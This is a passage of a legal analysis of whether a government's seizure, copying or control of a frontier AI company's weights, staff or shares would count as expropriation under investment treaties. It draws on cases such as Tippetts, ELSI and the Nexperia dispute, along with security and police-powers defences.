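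The tribunal in *Bridgestone v Panama* (2017), a dispute over tyre trademarks, held that a registered trademark counts as an investment only if its owner exploits it, for instance by making and selling tyres under it. Registration alone is not enough because it only stops competitors from using the mark. L's released models would easily meet a similar condition. A trained but unreleased model, which may be the one P wants most, might not, although L could argue that it uses the model in its own research.

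In all three cases the investor's rights came from the host state's own law. International law seldom creates the property it protects, so L's rights in A depend largely on what A's law recognises. Source code is the easiest case. EU copyright law, for example, protects an original computer program as a literary work. Weights are harder because an automated training process sets the numbers, and copyright usually requires a human author. McLaughlin points to Britain as an exception, because its 1988 copyright act gives a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it. Patents are also doubtful, since the European Patent Office regards an algorithm as mathematics unless it has a technical character, as in a heart monitor that detects irregular beats.

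Trade secret law is the best fit for model weights. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model meet these conditions as long as the company guards them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Mistral has done with several models, gives up this protection for them.

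Training data is the asset least certain to count as protected property. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, no published award has decided whether data is an investment. They suggest that it could qualify as know-how, a contractual right or intangible property. But many legal systems don't recognise data as property, and EU law gives individuals rights over their personal data. McLaughlin cites two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions.

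Much of L's training data probably belongs to other people. L can claim its own work in selecting, cleaning and labelling the material, but not the books and articles themselves. Lentner (2025) suggests in *Generative AI and Copyright in the EU and the US* that foreign authors and publishers might bring treaty claims of their own against states that let AI companies train on their works without paying.

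No tribunal has ruled on model weights either. A tribunal would probably accept them as part of L's business, and perhaps as a trade secret in their own right.

### Weights stored in several countries

The fund from C meets the rule that an investment must be in the host state's territory, because L is a company of A. But L may keep identical copies of its weights in A, in B and in rented data centres elsewhere, so it is much less clear where the weights are located as an investment.

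Tribunals have looked for real business in the host state. In *Bayview v Mexico* (2007), Texan water users who complained that Mexico was holding back water from a shared river lost because their water rights and farms were all in Texas. Apotex, a Canadian maker of generic drugs, lost against the United States because it made its products in Canada and only exported them to the United States. The Swiss inspection company SGS did better against the Philippines. Although it did most of its work abroad, the tribunal was satisfied by its liaison office in Manila, which employed several people and coordinated much of the operation.

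L could easily show that it has a protected investment in B, where it has a laboratory, staff and computers. Now suppose that L also keeps a backup of its weights on a rented server in state E, where it has no office or customers, and that E copies the backup. E would then have the whole model, but L would have a weak claim even if A and E had an investment treaty, because L does hardly any business in E.

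### A copy for the project, and a copy left with L

Suppose instead that A copies L's weights onto P's computers and leaves L with everything it had, including its own copy. P then offers the same models to the public. Assume for illustration that L's value falls from $800 billion to $700 billion, reducing the value of the stake held by the fund from C from $40 billion to $35 billion.

A would argue that it has taken nothing, because L can still run, sell and improve its models and has only gained a competitor. International courts have been reluctant to treat lost customers as lost property. Oscar Chinn, a British subject, ran a river transport business in the Belgian Congo. In 1931 Belgium told a partly state-owned carrier to cut its rates to almost nothing and promised to cover the losses, and Chinn had to stop trading. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against him in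 1934. It regarded goodwill and favourable business conditions as "transient circumstances" in which he had no vested right.

*Methanex v United States* (2005) supports the same conclusion. Methanex, a Canadian methanol producer, sought about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive made from methanol. The tribunal accepted that goodwill and market share can be part of the value of a business that a state has taken, but doubted that they could support a claim on their own. On this view, the fund's $5 billion is an ordinary business loss and A owes no compensation for expropriation.

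L's side would reply that P is using what L made to compete, whereas Chinn's competitor did not use Chinn's boats. They would argue that a secret is valuable to its owner because others don't have it, so exclusivity is the property, and A has taken it. The US Supreme Court reasoned much like this in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data Monsanto had submitted to get its pesticides approved. It held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the owner loses that property when the government discloses the data or lets others use it, even though the owner still has the data. The *Philip Morris* ruling also supports L's argument because it described a trademark as a right to keep others out. On this view, L has lost $100 billion of property, and the fund's share of that loss is $5 billion.

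The exclusivity argument seems better on whether L lost any property, but it may not win the case. A tribunal normally asks whether the investment as a whole has lost substantially all of its value, and L is still worth $700 billion. The tribunal in *Electrabel v Hungary* (2012) refused to let an investor treat one part of its business as a separate investment, because any investor could then pass the test by defining its investment narrowly enough. The fund from C would have particular trouble because it owns shares in the whole company.

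L's loss also depends on what P does with its copy. If P uses the weights only for its own research, L's customers and prices may hardly change. L would still have lost its exclusivity, but its loss might be closer to the licence fee a willing buyer would have paid. If A copied every later model as well, the loss could be far greater than $100 billion, because L would never again have exclusive use of a model.

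A pending case, *Einarsson v Canada*, raises much the same issue. Wolters Kluwer's *Einarsson v Canada and Data as Asset in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* calls it the first investor-state case about data. The Einarssons, a father and two sons with US citizenship, own Geophysical Service Incorporated (GSI), a Canadian company that surveyed the seabed and licensed the results to oil companies. To get survey permits, GSI had to give regulators some of its data. The law kept this data confidential for five years, which the regulators extended to ten or fifteen. After that, the regulators could release it, and oil companies could copy it from them, although GSI still had its own copy. In 2016 an Alberta court held that copyright can cover such data, but that the disclosure rules override it.

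The Einarsson family claims US$534.4 million. The tribunal held its hearing in March 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson* still lists the case as active. The claimants rely mainly on the company, their shares and their loans to it as their investment, not on the data itself. They argue that the company could not survive once others could copy its data.

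The Government of Canada's *Counter-Memorial on Jurisdiction, Merits and Damages* (2023) replies that GSI's exclusivity was always due to end with the confidentiality period, so the courts took away no right GSI had held. It adds that the released data was only part of the business, which had failed years earlier for other reasons. The Federal Court (2019) recorded that a Canadian judicial officer in a related lawsuit had already found that the disclosure rules limited GSI's rights from the moment it created the data, so there was nothing to expropriate.

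L's case would be stronger than GSI's if A had never warned L that others would get its weights. A could weaken future claims by passing a law that requires developers to deposit the weights of every new model with the government after two years. For models trained after that, A could argue that exclusivity beyond two years was never part of the property. *Ruckelshaus* also supports this argument. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law, because it knew by then how the government might use the data.

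### If only the staff move

Suppose instead that P hires L's researchers but takes none of its assets, such as its weights, code or computers. This could hurt L more than the copying did, since L might no longer be able to build a competitive next model. But the legal claim is weaker because L doesn't own its staff.

If P only offers better pay, *Oscar Chinn* almost completely answers L's claim. L could argue that it has lost know-how, which some treaties list as an investment. In *A11Y v Czech Republic* (2018), the tribunal accepted that the know-how and goodwill of a British company that made technology for blind people were protected investments, but the company lost the case. However, L still has whatever its researchers wrote down, and it never owned their skill.

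Companies can still pay a lot for a team of researchers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Britain's competition authority treated the team and its know-how as enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger. L could cite this as evidence of what it had lost, but the authority's definition does not bind an arbitral tribunal.

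L's position is stronger if A uses its legal powers to move the staff, for example by assigning them to P, cancelling their notice periods or forbidding frontier research outside P. Each measure would interfere with L's contracts or business, so the fund from C could claim unfair treatment even if it could not prove expropriation.

### Bans on forced technology transfer

Some treaties also give investors a claim that does not depend on expropriation. Article 8 of the 2012 US Model BIT, the United States' negotiating template, bars a state from requiring an investor to hand over "a particular technology, a production process, or other proprietary knowledge" to a person in its territory. The US-Singapore agreement has a similar ban, but many older European treaties lack one.

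This could be the fund's best claim for the copied weights, because it would not matter that L is still worth $700 billion. OGEL's *Theodore D. Einarsson and others v Canada ICSID Case No. UNCT/20/6* (2022) records that the Einarssons also plead a forced transfer as a separate breach. In *Archer Daniels Midland v Mexico* (2007), American producers of corn syrup challenged a Mexican tax on drinks sweetened with anything other than cane sugar. The tribunal rejected their expropriation claim but awarded them $33.5 million, partly because the tax broke the same article's ban on requiring companies to use local goods. The fund from C would still have to prove its own loss, and A could again argue that the loss was L's.

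The wording of the ban gives A several possible defences. The ban covers requirements, so A could argue that it required nothing of L if its own officials copied the weights from L's servers. The ban also allows a state to ask for technology in return for an advantage. Canada argues that GSI accepted disclosure as a condition of its survey permits. A could similarly offer L a contract with P in return for the weights, which would fit Forethought's plan to have private companies do the project's work. That argument is weaker if L cannot stay in business without the contract. The US model also exempts some compulsory licences and orders that remedy anti-competitive conduct.

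The location of P's computers could matter as well. The ban covers transfers to a person in the territory of the state that imposes the requirement. If A ordered L to send its weights to a data centre that P runs in B, A could argue that the ban did not apply.

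## When government control of a company becomes expropriation

A government can take control of a company without owning it. Most investment treaties therefore cover measures "equivalent" or "tantamount" to expropriation as well as open seizures, and a foreign shareholder may have a claim even if it still legally owns its shares. It is difficult to decide how much control the government must take before it owes compensation. Several of the leading cases began when a government sent an official to manage a foreign-owned company.

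### Direct, indirect and creeping expropriation

Direct expropriation is usually easy to recognise because a law, decree or seizure transfers the investor's title. Indirect expropriation is harder to recognise because it leaves title in place. It is called creeping expropriation when the state deprives the investor of its investment through a series of measures, even if no single measure is an expropriation by itself.

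In 1998 Argentina hired a subsidiary of the German technology group Siemens to build a national system for identity cards and immigration control. A new government suspended the work in 2000, spent months trying to renegotiate, and cancelled the contract by decree in 2001. The tribunal in *Siemens v Argentina* (2007) compared the last step in a creeping expropriation to the straw that breaks the camel's back. It found that Argentina had expropriated Siemens's investment and awarded the company about $218 million.

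State A could absorb company L in much the same way. It might begin with reporting duties, then require approval for each training run, then appoint directors and finally decide who may buy L's models. The fund from C would have to show that these steps together deprived it of substantially all of its investment, but not that any one of them was an expropriation. Its loss might be too small if it sued early, but if it waited, it might miss a deadline, which under American treaties is three years from when the investor learned, or should have learned, of the breach and the loss.

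### How much control or value the investor must lose

Pope & Talbot, an American timber company, owned sawmills in British Columbia that sold most of their wood to the United States. In 1996 Canada agreed to limit these exports and began charging fees on anything above a quota. The company argued that Canada had taken its access to the American market. In *Pope & Talbot v Canada* (2000) the tribunal accepted that market access could be a protected interest, but found no expropriation because the company was still exporting large quantities at a profit. The tribunal also noted that Canada had not replaced the company's directors or managers, supervised or detained its staff, taken its revenue or stopped it from paying dividends.

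Later tribunals have used similar lists. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, a commentary on the Nexperia dispute, quotes one from *Sempra v Argentina* (2007), in which the signs of substantial deprivation include running a company's daily operations and depriving it of control "in whole or in part". Sempra, an American energy company, had stakes in two Argentine gas distributors and lost heavily when Argentina froze their tariffs, as CMS did. Both investors failed to prove expropriation because Argentina had left the companies' owners in charge, though both won on unfair treatment. (An ICSID committee annulled the *Sempra* award in 2010 on another point.)

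An investor that keeps control of its property can also win if it can no longer use it. Metalclad, an American waste company, built a hazardous waste landfill in central Mexico after federal officials assured it that it had all the necessary permits. The municipality then refused a building permit, and in 1997 the state governor declared the area a nature reserve for rare cacti. The landfill never opened. In *Metalclad v Mexico* (2000), the tribunal awarded the company $16.7 million and defined expropriation broadly, to include incidental interference that deprives an owner of a "significant part" of the expected economic benefit. A Canadian judge who reviewed the award said this definition would cover an ordinary change in zoning rules. Metalclad lost all use of the site, which is more than the definition requires, and most later tribunals have required a loss close to that.

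Treaties do not set a percentage of value that a company must lose before government control counts as expropriation, and tribunals rarely name one. A loss of value alone is seldom enough unless it is nearly total.

### Temporary managers, duration and intent

After the 1979 revolution, Iran appointed "temporary managers" to run many foreign-owned businesses. American owners brought claims before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up in 1981 as part of the agreement that freed the hostages taken at the American embassy in Tehran.

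In *Starrett Housing v Iran* (1983), the tribunal held that Iran had expropriated an American builder's property by appointing a temporary manager to its housing project. Starrett was building a large estate of flats in Tehran through an Iranian subsidiary when the housing ministry made the appointment in January 1980. Iran argued that it had expropriated nothing, since Starrett was free to come back and finish the flats. The tribunal found that Starrett lost its property when the manager arrived, because it could no longer run the project or decide how to use it. Strikes, shortages and threats had already disrupted the work, but the tribunal did not treat these as expropriation, since investors everywhere bear the risk of strikes and even revolution.

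In *Tippetts v TAMS-AFFA* (1984), an American engineering firm owned half of a partnership working on Tehran's new airport. A manager appointed by the Iranian government signed cheques and made decisions without consulting the firm, and after the seizure of the US embassy the partnership stopped answering the firm's messages. The tribunal held that government control of property is not automatically a taking, but becomes one once the owner has lost fundamental rights of ownership and the loss is "not merely ephemeral". It found that this had happened by March 1980, several months after the manager's appointment, and awarded the firm about $5.6 million.

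There is no fixed period after which a loss stops being ephemeral. In *Wena Hotels v Egypt* (2000), an Egyptian state company seized two hotels that it had leased to a British firm and kept them for nearly a year, which the tribunal considered long enough. In *S.D. Myers v Canada* (2000), Canada closed its border to exports of a toxic waste for about sixteen months, but the tribunal found no expropriation because the closure had only delayed the plans of S.D. Myers, an American waste company. The number of months seems to matter less than what the investor still has in the meantime, since S.D. Myers kept its business while Wena lost its hotels.

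The effect of a state's actions matters more than its intent, as the *Tippetts* tribunal said expressly. The claimant in *Biloune v Ghana* (1989), a Syrian businessman, was turning a seaside restaurant in Accra into a resort. Officials ordered him to stop because he lacked a building permit, and the city demolished part of the site. The authorities then held him for thirteen days without charge and deported him. The tribunal could not tell why they had done this and said it did not need to know. It found that Ghana had in effect expropriated the project, because Biloune had been running it himself and his removal ended it for good. An AI company could be vulnerable in the same way if a government barred a few essential people from working there.

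Recent treaties give the state's purpose more weight. The US Model BIT requires tribunals to consider the economic impact of a measure, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. States also rely on the police powers doctrine, under which they owe no compensation for genuine regulation in the public interest.

### ELSI: a control order over a failing company

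In 1989 the International Court of Justice ruled on a control order over Elettronica Sicula (ELSI), a technology manufacturer in Palermo. ELSI employed about 900 people and made microwave tubes, X-ray tubes and semiconductors. The American defence company Raytheon owned all of it, directly and through a subsidiary. ELSI never earned enough to cover its debts and past losses, and Raytheon could not find an Italian partner. In March 1968 Raytheon decided to close the plant and sell the assets in an orderly way, and on 29 March ELSI sent dismissal letters to most of its workers.

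On 1 April the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the plant for six months, citing the lost jobs and the risk of unrest. Workers occupied the building. ELSI filed for bankruptcy later that month and blamed the requisition. It had appealed to the prefect, the central government's representative in the province, who took sixteen months to annul the mayor's order. By then a subsidiary of IRI, an Italian state holding company, had agreed to buy the plant from the bankruptcy estate.

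The United States sued Italy under their 1948 friendship treaty and asked for about $12.7 million. It argued that the mayor had taken away Raytheon's right to manage its own company and so deprived it of the proceeds of an orderly sale. A five-judge chamber ruled for Italy by four votes to one. The judges accepted that a requisition normally deprives owners of an important part of their control, but they doubted that Raytheon still had much to lose. ELSI itself had estimated that a quick sale would raise about 10.8 billion lire, less than its debts of about 13.1 billion. A better price depended on patient creditors and cooperative workers. The judges decided that the underlying cause of the loss was ELSI's "headlong course towards insolvency".

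The chamber also rejected the argument that the requisition was arbitrary. The prefect had found it unlawful under Italian law, but the judges held that this did not by itself make it arbitrary. They described arbitrariness as "an act which shocks, or at least surprises, a sense of juridical propriety". Judge Schwebel, the American member of the chamber, dissented. He thought Raytheon had a right to wind up its company on its own terms and that losing this right was a real injury, even if nobody could say exactly how much a sale would have raised.

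Investors in failing companies have had similar trouble under modern treaties. In *Biwater Gauff v Tanzania* (2008), the government deported the managers of a struggling water company and occupied its offices. The tribunal found an expropriation but awarded no damages, because the company was already worth nothing.

A could hardly make this argument about L while L was worth $800 billion. But an AI company that spends more than it earns depends on new funding, and talk of a takeover may frighten investors away. By the time A acted, it might be able to argue that L was failing anyway, though L would reply that A had caused the failure.

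### Nexperia: the Dutch order and the court measures

Nexperia, a former division of Philips based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

The dispute grew out of American export controls. The United States put Wingtech on its list of restricted companies in December 2024 and later decided to extend the restrictions to any business at least half owned by a listed company. According to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), US officials and the Dutch foreign ministry discussed a possible exemption for Nexperia in June 2025, but the Americans would probably want the company to replace its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also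 founded Wingtech.

On 30 September 2025, the day the new American rule came out, the Dutch economy minister issued an order on Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had used this emergency law since it came into force in 1952 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). For one year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business or staff without permission, and the minister could block or reverse decisions he considered harmful. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gave "serious governance shortcomings" as the reason and added that regular production could continue.

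The next day Nexperia itself asked the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate how the company was being run. By 7 October the court had suspended Zhang and moved all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia's holding company to an administrator. China meanwhile banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and car plants began to run short of chips.

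The minister suspended his order on 19 November but did not revoke it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension a constructive step after talks with China. Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because, as Nexperia stressed, the court's ruling did not depend on the order. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation. According to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*, the court's interim measures will stay in force until it decides otherwise, and permanent ones could follow.

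By December 2026 Wingtech had been without control of Nexperia for fourteen months. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on 11 November the court confirmed that its appointed officials may ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" plan that would leave it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate anyone and say that nobody has decided to reduce Wingtech's stake.

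No tribunal is known to be hearing Wingtech's treaty claim. *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026) reported that Wingtech gave notice of the dispute on 15 October 2025 and wanted up to $8 billion. The six months for negotiation ended in April 2026. Wingtech was still preparing its case in May, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*, and no filing had been reported by early December. The claim would go to ICSID under the treaty between China and the Netherlands, which is recent enough to avoid the limit in older Chinese treaties that allowed arbitration only over compensation.

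The companies are also fighting in national courts. Wingtech is suing Nexperia and several of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), which is separate from the $8 billion treaty claim. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

### Did the Netherlands expropriate Wingtech?

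Chen and Wang, lawyers in Shanghai, argue in *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026) that the Dutch measures amounted to expropriation. They rely on the *Metalclad* definition and say that the measures made Wingtech's right to manage Nexperia worthless. They add that the Dutch government had approved Wingtech's purchase and took a drastic measure without first trying milder ones. Later events have strengthened their case. Wingtech has been shut out for longer than Wena was. It has had no access to the records of Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China since September 2025, and its auditor would not approve its 2025 accounts.

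The Netherlands has a good answer to a claim based on the minister's order, which was active for only seven weeks. *A Crash Foretold?* considers an expropriation claim doubtful because the minister had not blocked any of Nexperia's decisions. He also had not appointed a manager, whereas Iran did in *Starrett*.

The Enterprise Chamber, not the minister, removed Zhang and took away Wingtech's votes, although Chen and Wang treat the court's measures and the minister's as one. According to Techzine, the Dutch lawyer Onno Hennis told a newspaper that any damage may stem more from the court than from the minister. The Netherlands could still be liable, because a state is responsible in international law for what its courts do. In *Saipem v Bangladesh* (2009), a tribunal found an expropriation where local courts had wrongly nullified an arbitral award in favour of an Italian pipeline builder. But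 tribunals usually require serious misconduct by a court before they hold the state liable, and they often expect the investor to have appealed first. The Enterprise Chamber used powers that it also applies to companies with Dutch owners.

Wingtech's best reply is that the minister and the court acted together. Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle* reports that Wingtech's November 2025 appeal challenged decisions taken "in a single day" and the Dutch state's role in them. If Wingtech could prove coordination, a tribunal might treat the whole sequence as a creeping expropriation. Otherwise, the claim would probably depend on whether the court acted improperly.

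The Netherlands can also argue that Wingtech still owns something valuable. Huxiu's *闻泰不愿向荷兰认输，但时间不多了* (2026), a Chinese business commentary, reports that Wingtech's accounts include an item valued at 23.4 billion yuan (roughly $3.5 billion), which consists mainly of its stake in Nexperia's business outside China. Nexperia's revenue fell by only about 1% in 2025, to $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The $1.18 billion in losses came from the separation of Nexperia's five Chinese subsidiaries, and each side blames the other for the separation.

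The loss may be temporary. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that Stefan Tilger, Nexperia's interim chief executive, has said the two halves of the company could reunite. According to Huxiu, he also said that Wingtech should receive fair compensation if the split becomes permanent. But the halves are building separate supply chains, so Wingtech might get back a company quite different from the one it lost. If the officials sold a controlling stake without Wingtech's consent, its expropriation claim would be much stronger.

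A claim of unfair treatment looks more promising, since Wingtech would not need to have lost nearly everything. Wingtech could argue that the minister used a wartime law when there was no emergency, and that his real aim was to satisfy the United States. According to Wolters Kluwer, this is arguable but far from certain. The law already existed when Wingtech bought Nexperia, so a careful investor could have foreseen its use. Even a misuse of domestic law may not be enough, because the tribunal in *Gavrilović v Croatia* (2018) required "a blatant disregard of the applicable law" or bad faith.

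Wingtech could also invoke the treaty's promise that investors may transfer their capital abroad. In *Karkey v Pakistan* (2017) the tribunal applied such a promise to ships Pakistan had detained, so such promises can cover more than money. An AI investor might try the same argument if a government forbade a company to send chips or model weights abroad.

### A scale of measures against L

A and B could bring L into the joint project P in many ways without taking its shares. The table shows how seven measures would affect the $40 billion stake held by the fund from C.

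| Measure | Effect on the fund's stake | Expropriation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A receives 10% of L in new shares without paying | Falls to $36 billion | Very unlikely |
| A appoints some of L's directors | Little immediate change | Unlikely |
| L must license its models to P | Depends on the fee | Unlikely |
| A controls L by temporary order | Fund keeps its shares, but L's owners lose control | Depends on duration and lasting damage |
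| A caps training compute | Could lose most of its value | Uncertain |
| A forces L to merge with other companies | Shares in the merged company replace shares in L | Likely |
| A transfers every share to P | Fund loses everything | Certain |

**A small government shareholding.** In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grants the government had already promised. In the summer of 2026 American politicians were discussing partial government ownership of AI companies, which could take a similar form. If L gave A new shares amounting to 10% of the company, the fund's holding would shrink from 5% to 4.5%. The fund would lose $4 billion, which is a large sum but only a tenth of its investment. The answer could change if A instead took a tenth of each shareholder's existing shares. The fund would lose the same $4 billion, but it would also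 lose title to particular shares, which is direct expropriation of those shares.

A would argue that L's board agreed to the deal. But in *Desert Line v Yemen* (2008), the tribunal disregarded a settlement that an Omani road builder had signed under physical and financial pressure, and found that Yemen had treated the company unfairly. A threat to withhold government contracts is much milder, so the fund would need good evidence that L had no real choice.

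**Government directors.** Appointing one or two directors whom the others can outvote would leave L's management in place. A veto is more intrusive but still falls short of running the company. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in 2025, it accepted a "golden share" that lets the US government veto steps such as moving production abroad. Under the *Pope & Talbot* and *Tippetts* reasoning, A would come close to expropriation once the directors it appointed chose the managers and made everyday decisions without the owners.

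**Compulsory licensing.** L would keep its models and go on selling them, so the fund would have the same difficulty as with the copied weights. A reasonable fee would weaken the fund's claim further. The US Model BIT also exempts compulsory licences that comply with the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. A might not be able to use this exemption for model weights, because that agreement has rules for compulsory licensing of patents but not of trade secrets.

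**A temporary control order.** An order that let P run L for six weeks during an emergency would probably not be an expropriation. If it lasted a year, *Tippetts* and *Wena* would support a claim by L's owners, particularly if A kept renewing the order. The owners could add that a year is a very long time in AI. If P stopped L from training new models for that long, they might get back a company whose products were out of date and whose researchers had left. No tribunal has considered this argument, but *Biloune* supports it, because a short intervention in that case did permanent damage. A control order can also be the first step towards a transfer of ownership, as it was at British Steel.

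Unlike Starrett, the fund from C never had control, because it owned only 5% of L, so A could argue that the fund had no control to lose. The fund would have to show that its votes and dividends and the resale value of its shares had become almost worthless.

A cap on training compute interferes least with management but may do the most financial harm, depending on its level. L might build a good business under Forethought's threshold of 10²⁷ operations but none under the 10²⁴ suggested for MAGIC, which is a thousand times lower. If the cap cut L's value by 90%, leaving the fund with $4 billion, the fund would compare itself to Metalclad, whose landfill was useless without permission to operate. In response, A would cite *Feldman v Mexico* (2002), in which an American who exported cigarettes from Mexico lost the tax rebates that made his business profitable. The tribunal found no expropriation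 because he still controlled his company and could export other things. L could likewise still sell its existing models. Exempting P from the cap would weaken A's case, since A would then look less like a regulator and more like a competitor removing a rival.

**A forced merger.** Suppose A merges L with a rival of equal value, and the fund receives 2.5% of a company worth $1.6 trillion. The fund's stake is still worth $40 billion on paper, but it has lost the shares it chose to buy. In 2007, Venezuela similarly ordered foreign oil companies to convert their projects into joint ventures with a state majority. Chevron, Total and others accepted smaller stakes. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and lost their projects, and tribunals in both cases found expropriation. A could argue that the new shares were full compensation, but that argument would be weaker if the shares carried no votes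 or the fund could not sell them.

**Full transfer to P.** If A transfers the shares, the fund from C does not need to prove substantial deprivation. If A takes L's assets instead, the fund must show that its shares have lost nearly all their value. GAMI, an American company, failed to show this. It held about 14% of a Mexican group from which Mexico seized five sugar mills in 2001. Mexican courts later returned some of the mills, and the tribunal was not persuaded that GAMI's shares had become worthless. The fund would have a better case than GAMI if A took everything L owned.

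## When safety or national security excuses the state

Even if the fund from C has lost its whole investment, A may owe it nothing. A government that ended private development of frontier AI would probably say it was protecting the public, and international law offers three ways to turn that into a defence. Under the police powers doctrine, genuine and even-handed regulation is not expropriation. An essential security exception, if the treaty has one, exempts security measures from the treaty's obligations. Necessity, a rule of customary law, can excuse a state that breaks its obligations in an emergency. Lightfoot and colleagues expect states to rely on police powers and security exceptions in disputes with technology companies, but doubt that necessity will help them much.

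### Police powers

"Police powers" is an American term for a government's general power to protect health, safety and public order. Few people would expect a state to compensate the foreign owner of a restaurant it closed for poisoning customers. It is harder to say whether a state owes compensation when a new rule destroys a business that was previously lawful.

The *Methanex* tribunal, which rejected the claim over California's ban on a petrol additive, read the doctrine broadly. It held that a non-discriminatory regulation, made for a public purpose and with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate. Methanex had received no such promise, and it had entered a market where regulators were widely known to review chemicals constantly and often ban them.

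In *Saluka v Czech Republic* (2006), the tribunal applied the police powers doctrine and rejected an expropriation claim, although it accepted that the investor had lost its investment. Saluka, a Dutch company in the Japanese Nomura group, owned about 46% of the Czech bank IPB. When IPB came close to collapse in 2000, the central bank put it under forced administration, and the administrator sold the bank's business to a competitor for one crown. The tribunal found no expropriation because the central bank had acted lawfully to protect the banking system. Saluka still won its claim of unfair treatment because the government had helped other large banks with their bad debts but not IPB. The tribunal acknowledged that international law had not yet defined which regulations fall within the police powers.

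The tribunal in *Philip Morris v Uruguay* added a test of proportionality. Uruguay had limited each cigarette brand to a single version and required health warnings covering 80% of the pack. The tribunal held that such measures are not expropriation if the state adopts them in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to their aim. Uruguay did not have to prove that each rule had reduced smoking, only that it was reasonable when adopted. One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented in part because he considered the single-version rule arbitrary.

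Some treaties now include the doctrine in their text. Under Annex B of the 2012 US Model BIT, non-discriminatory regulation to protect public welfare, including health and safety, is not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". The annex does not define these circumstances. Letters attached to the US-Singapore agreement use the same wording, so it would apply to GIC's stake in Anthropic. The EU's investment agreement with Singapore contains a similar rule, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors*.

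*Santa Elena v Costa Rica* (2000) is the usual authority against the doctrine. In 1978 Costa Rica expropriated a largely American-owned estate to enlarge a national park. The tribunal awarded the owners $16 million and held that a state must pay for property it expropriates for environmental reasons, "no matter how laudable and beneficial to society as a whole" its measures are. The case shows that a good purpose does not remove the duty to pay once a state has expropriated something. It does not settle whether a regulation that leaves title with the owner is expropriation, because Costa Rica had openly taken the land and the parties disagreed only about the price.

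The tribunal in *Tecmed v Mexico* (2003) took a position between these two. Mexico had refused to renew a Spanish company's permit for a hazardous waste landfill after local protests. The tribunal asked whether the burden on the investor was proportionate to the aim. It found that the company's breaches of its permit were minor, that nobody had shown a real threat to health, and that officials were mainly responding to the protests. It awarded the company about $5.5 million. Under this approach, a heavier loss needs a stronger justification. This could help or hurt A, because the fund's loss would be enormous, but so are the dangers some researchers attribute to frontier AI.

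### Essential security exceptions

Only a minority of BITs have an essential security exception, as Wolters Kluwer notes. The wording of the exception determines whether the state or a tribunal judges what the state's security requires.

A self-judging clause covers measures that the state "considers necessary" for its essential security. The United States has used this wording in its BITs with Uruguay and Rwanda and in its agreement with Singapore. In *Djibouti v France* (2008), the International Court of Justice held that a state using a self-judging clause must still act in good faith. GIC could therefore argue that the United States had used security as a pretext for seizing Anthropic, but it would need strong evidence.

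Samsung and SK hynix would have even less chance. A footnote in the agreement between South Korea and the United States provides that if a state invokes the security exception in an arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The American agreement with Colombia has the same footnote. Colombian prosecutors seized a property development near Medellín over suspected links to drug money, and its American investors lost their claim in *Seda v Colombia* (2024) because of the footnote.

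Older treaties usually leave more to the judges. The friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice did not accept that the American trade embargo met this condition. The United States had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for four years before it imposed the embargo in May 1985, and the Court saw no evidence that those policies had since become a threat. The treaty between the United States and Japan has similar wording. If the United States took over OpenAI and Japan sued over SoftBank's stake, the Court could decide for itself whether American security required the takeover.

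It is also unclear which dangers from AI count as essential security interests. An attack with an AI-designed weapon clearly would. *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* (2026), a survey by the law firm White & Case, adds espionage and politically biased output as grounds states may invoke. McLaughlin argues that existing exceptions are too narrow for many of the concerns behind AI regulation. Treaties with broader exceptions for health or the environment may not help states either. In *Eco Oro v Colombia* (2021), a dispute over gold mining in protected highlands, a majority of the tribunal held that an environmental exception allowed Colombia to restrict mining but did not remove its duty to compensate.

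### Devas and Deutsche Telekom

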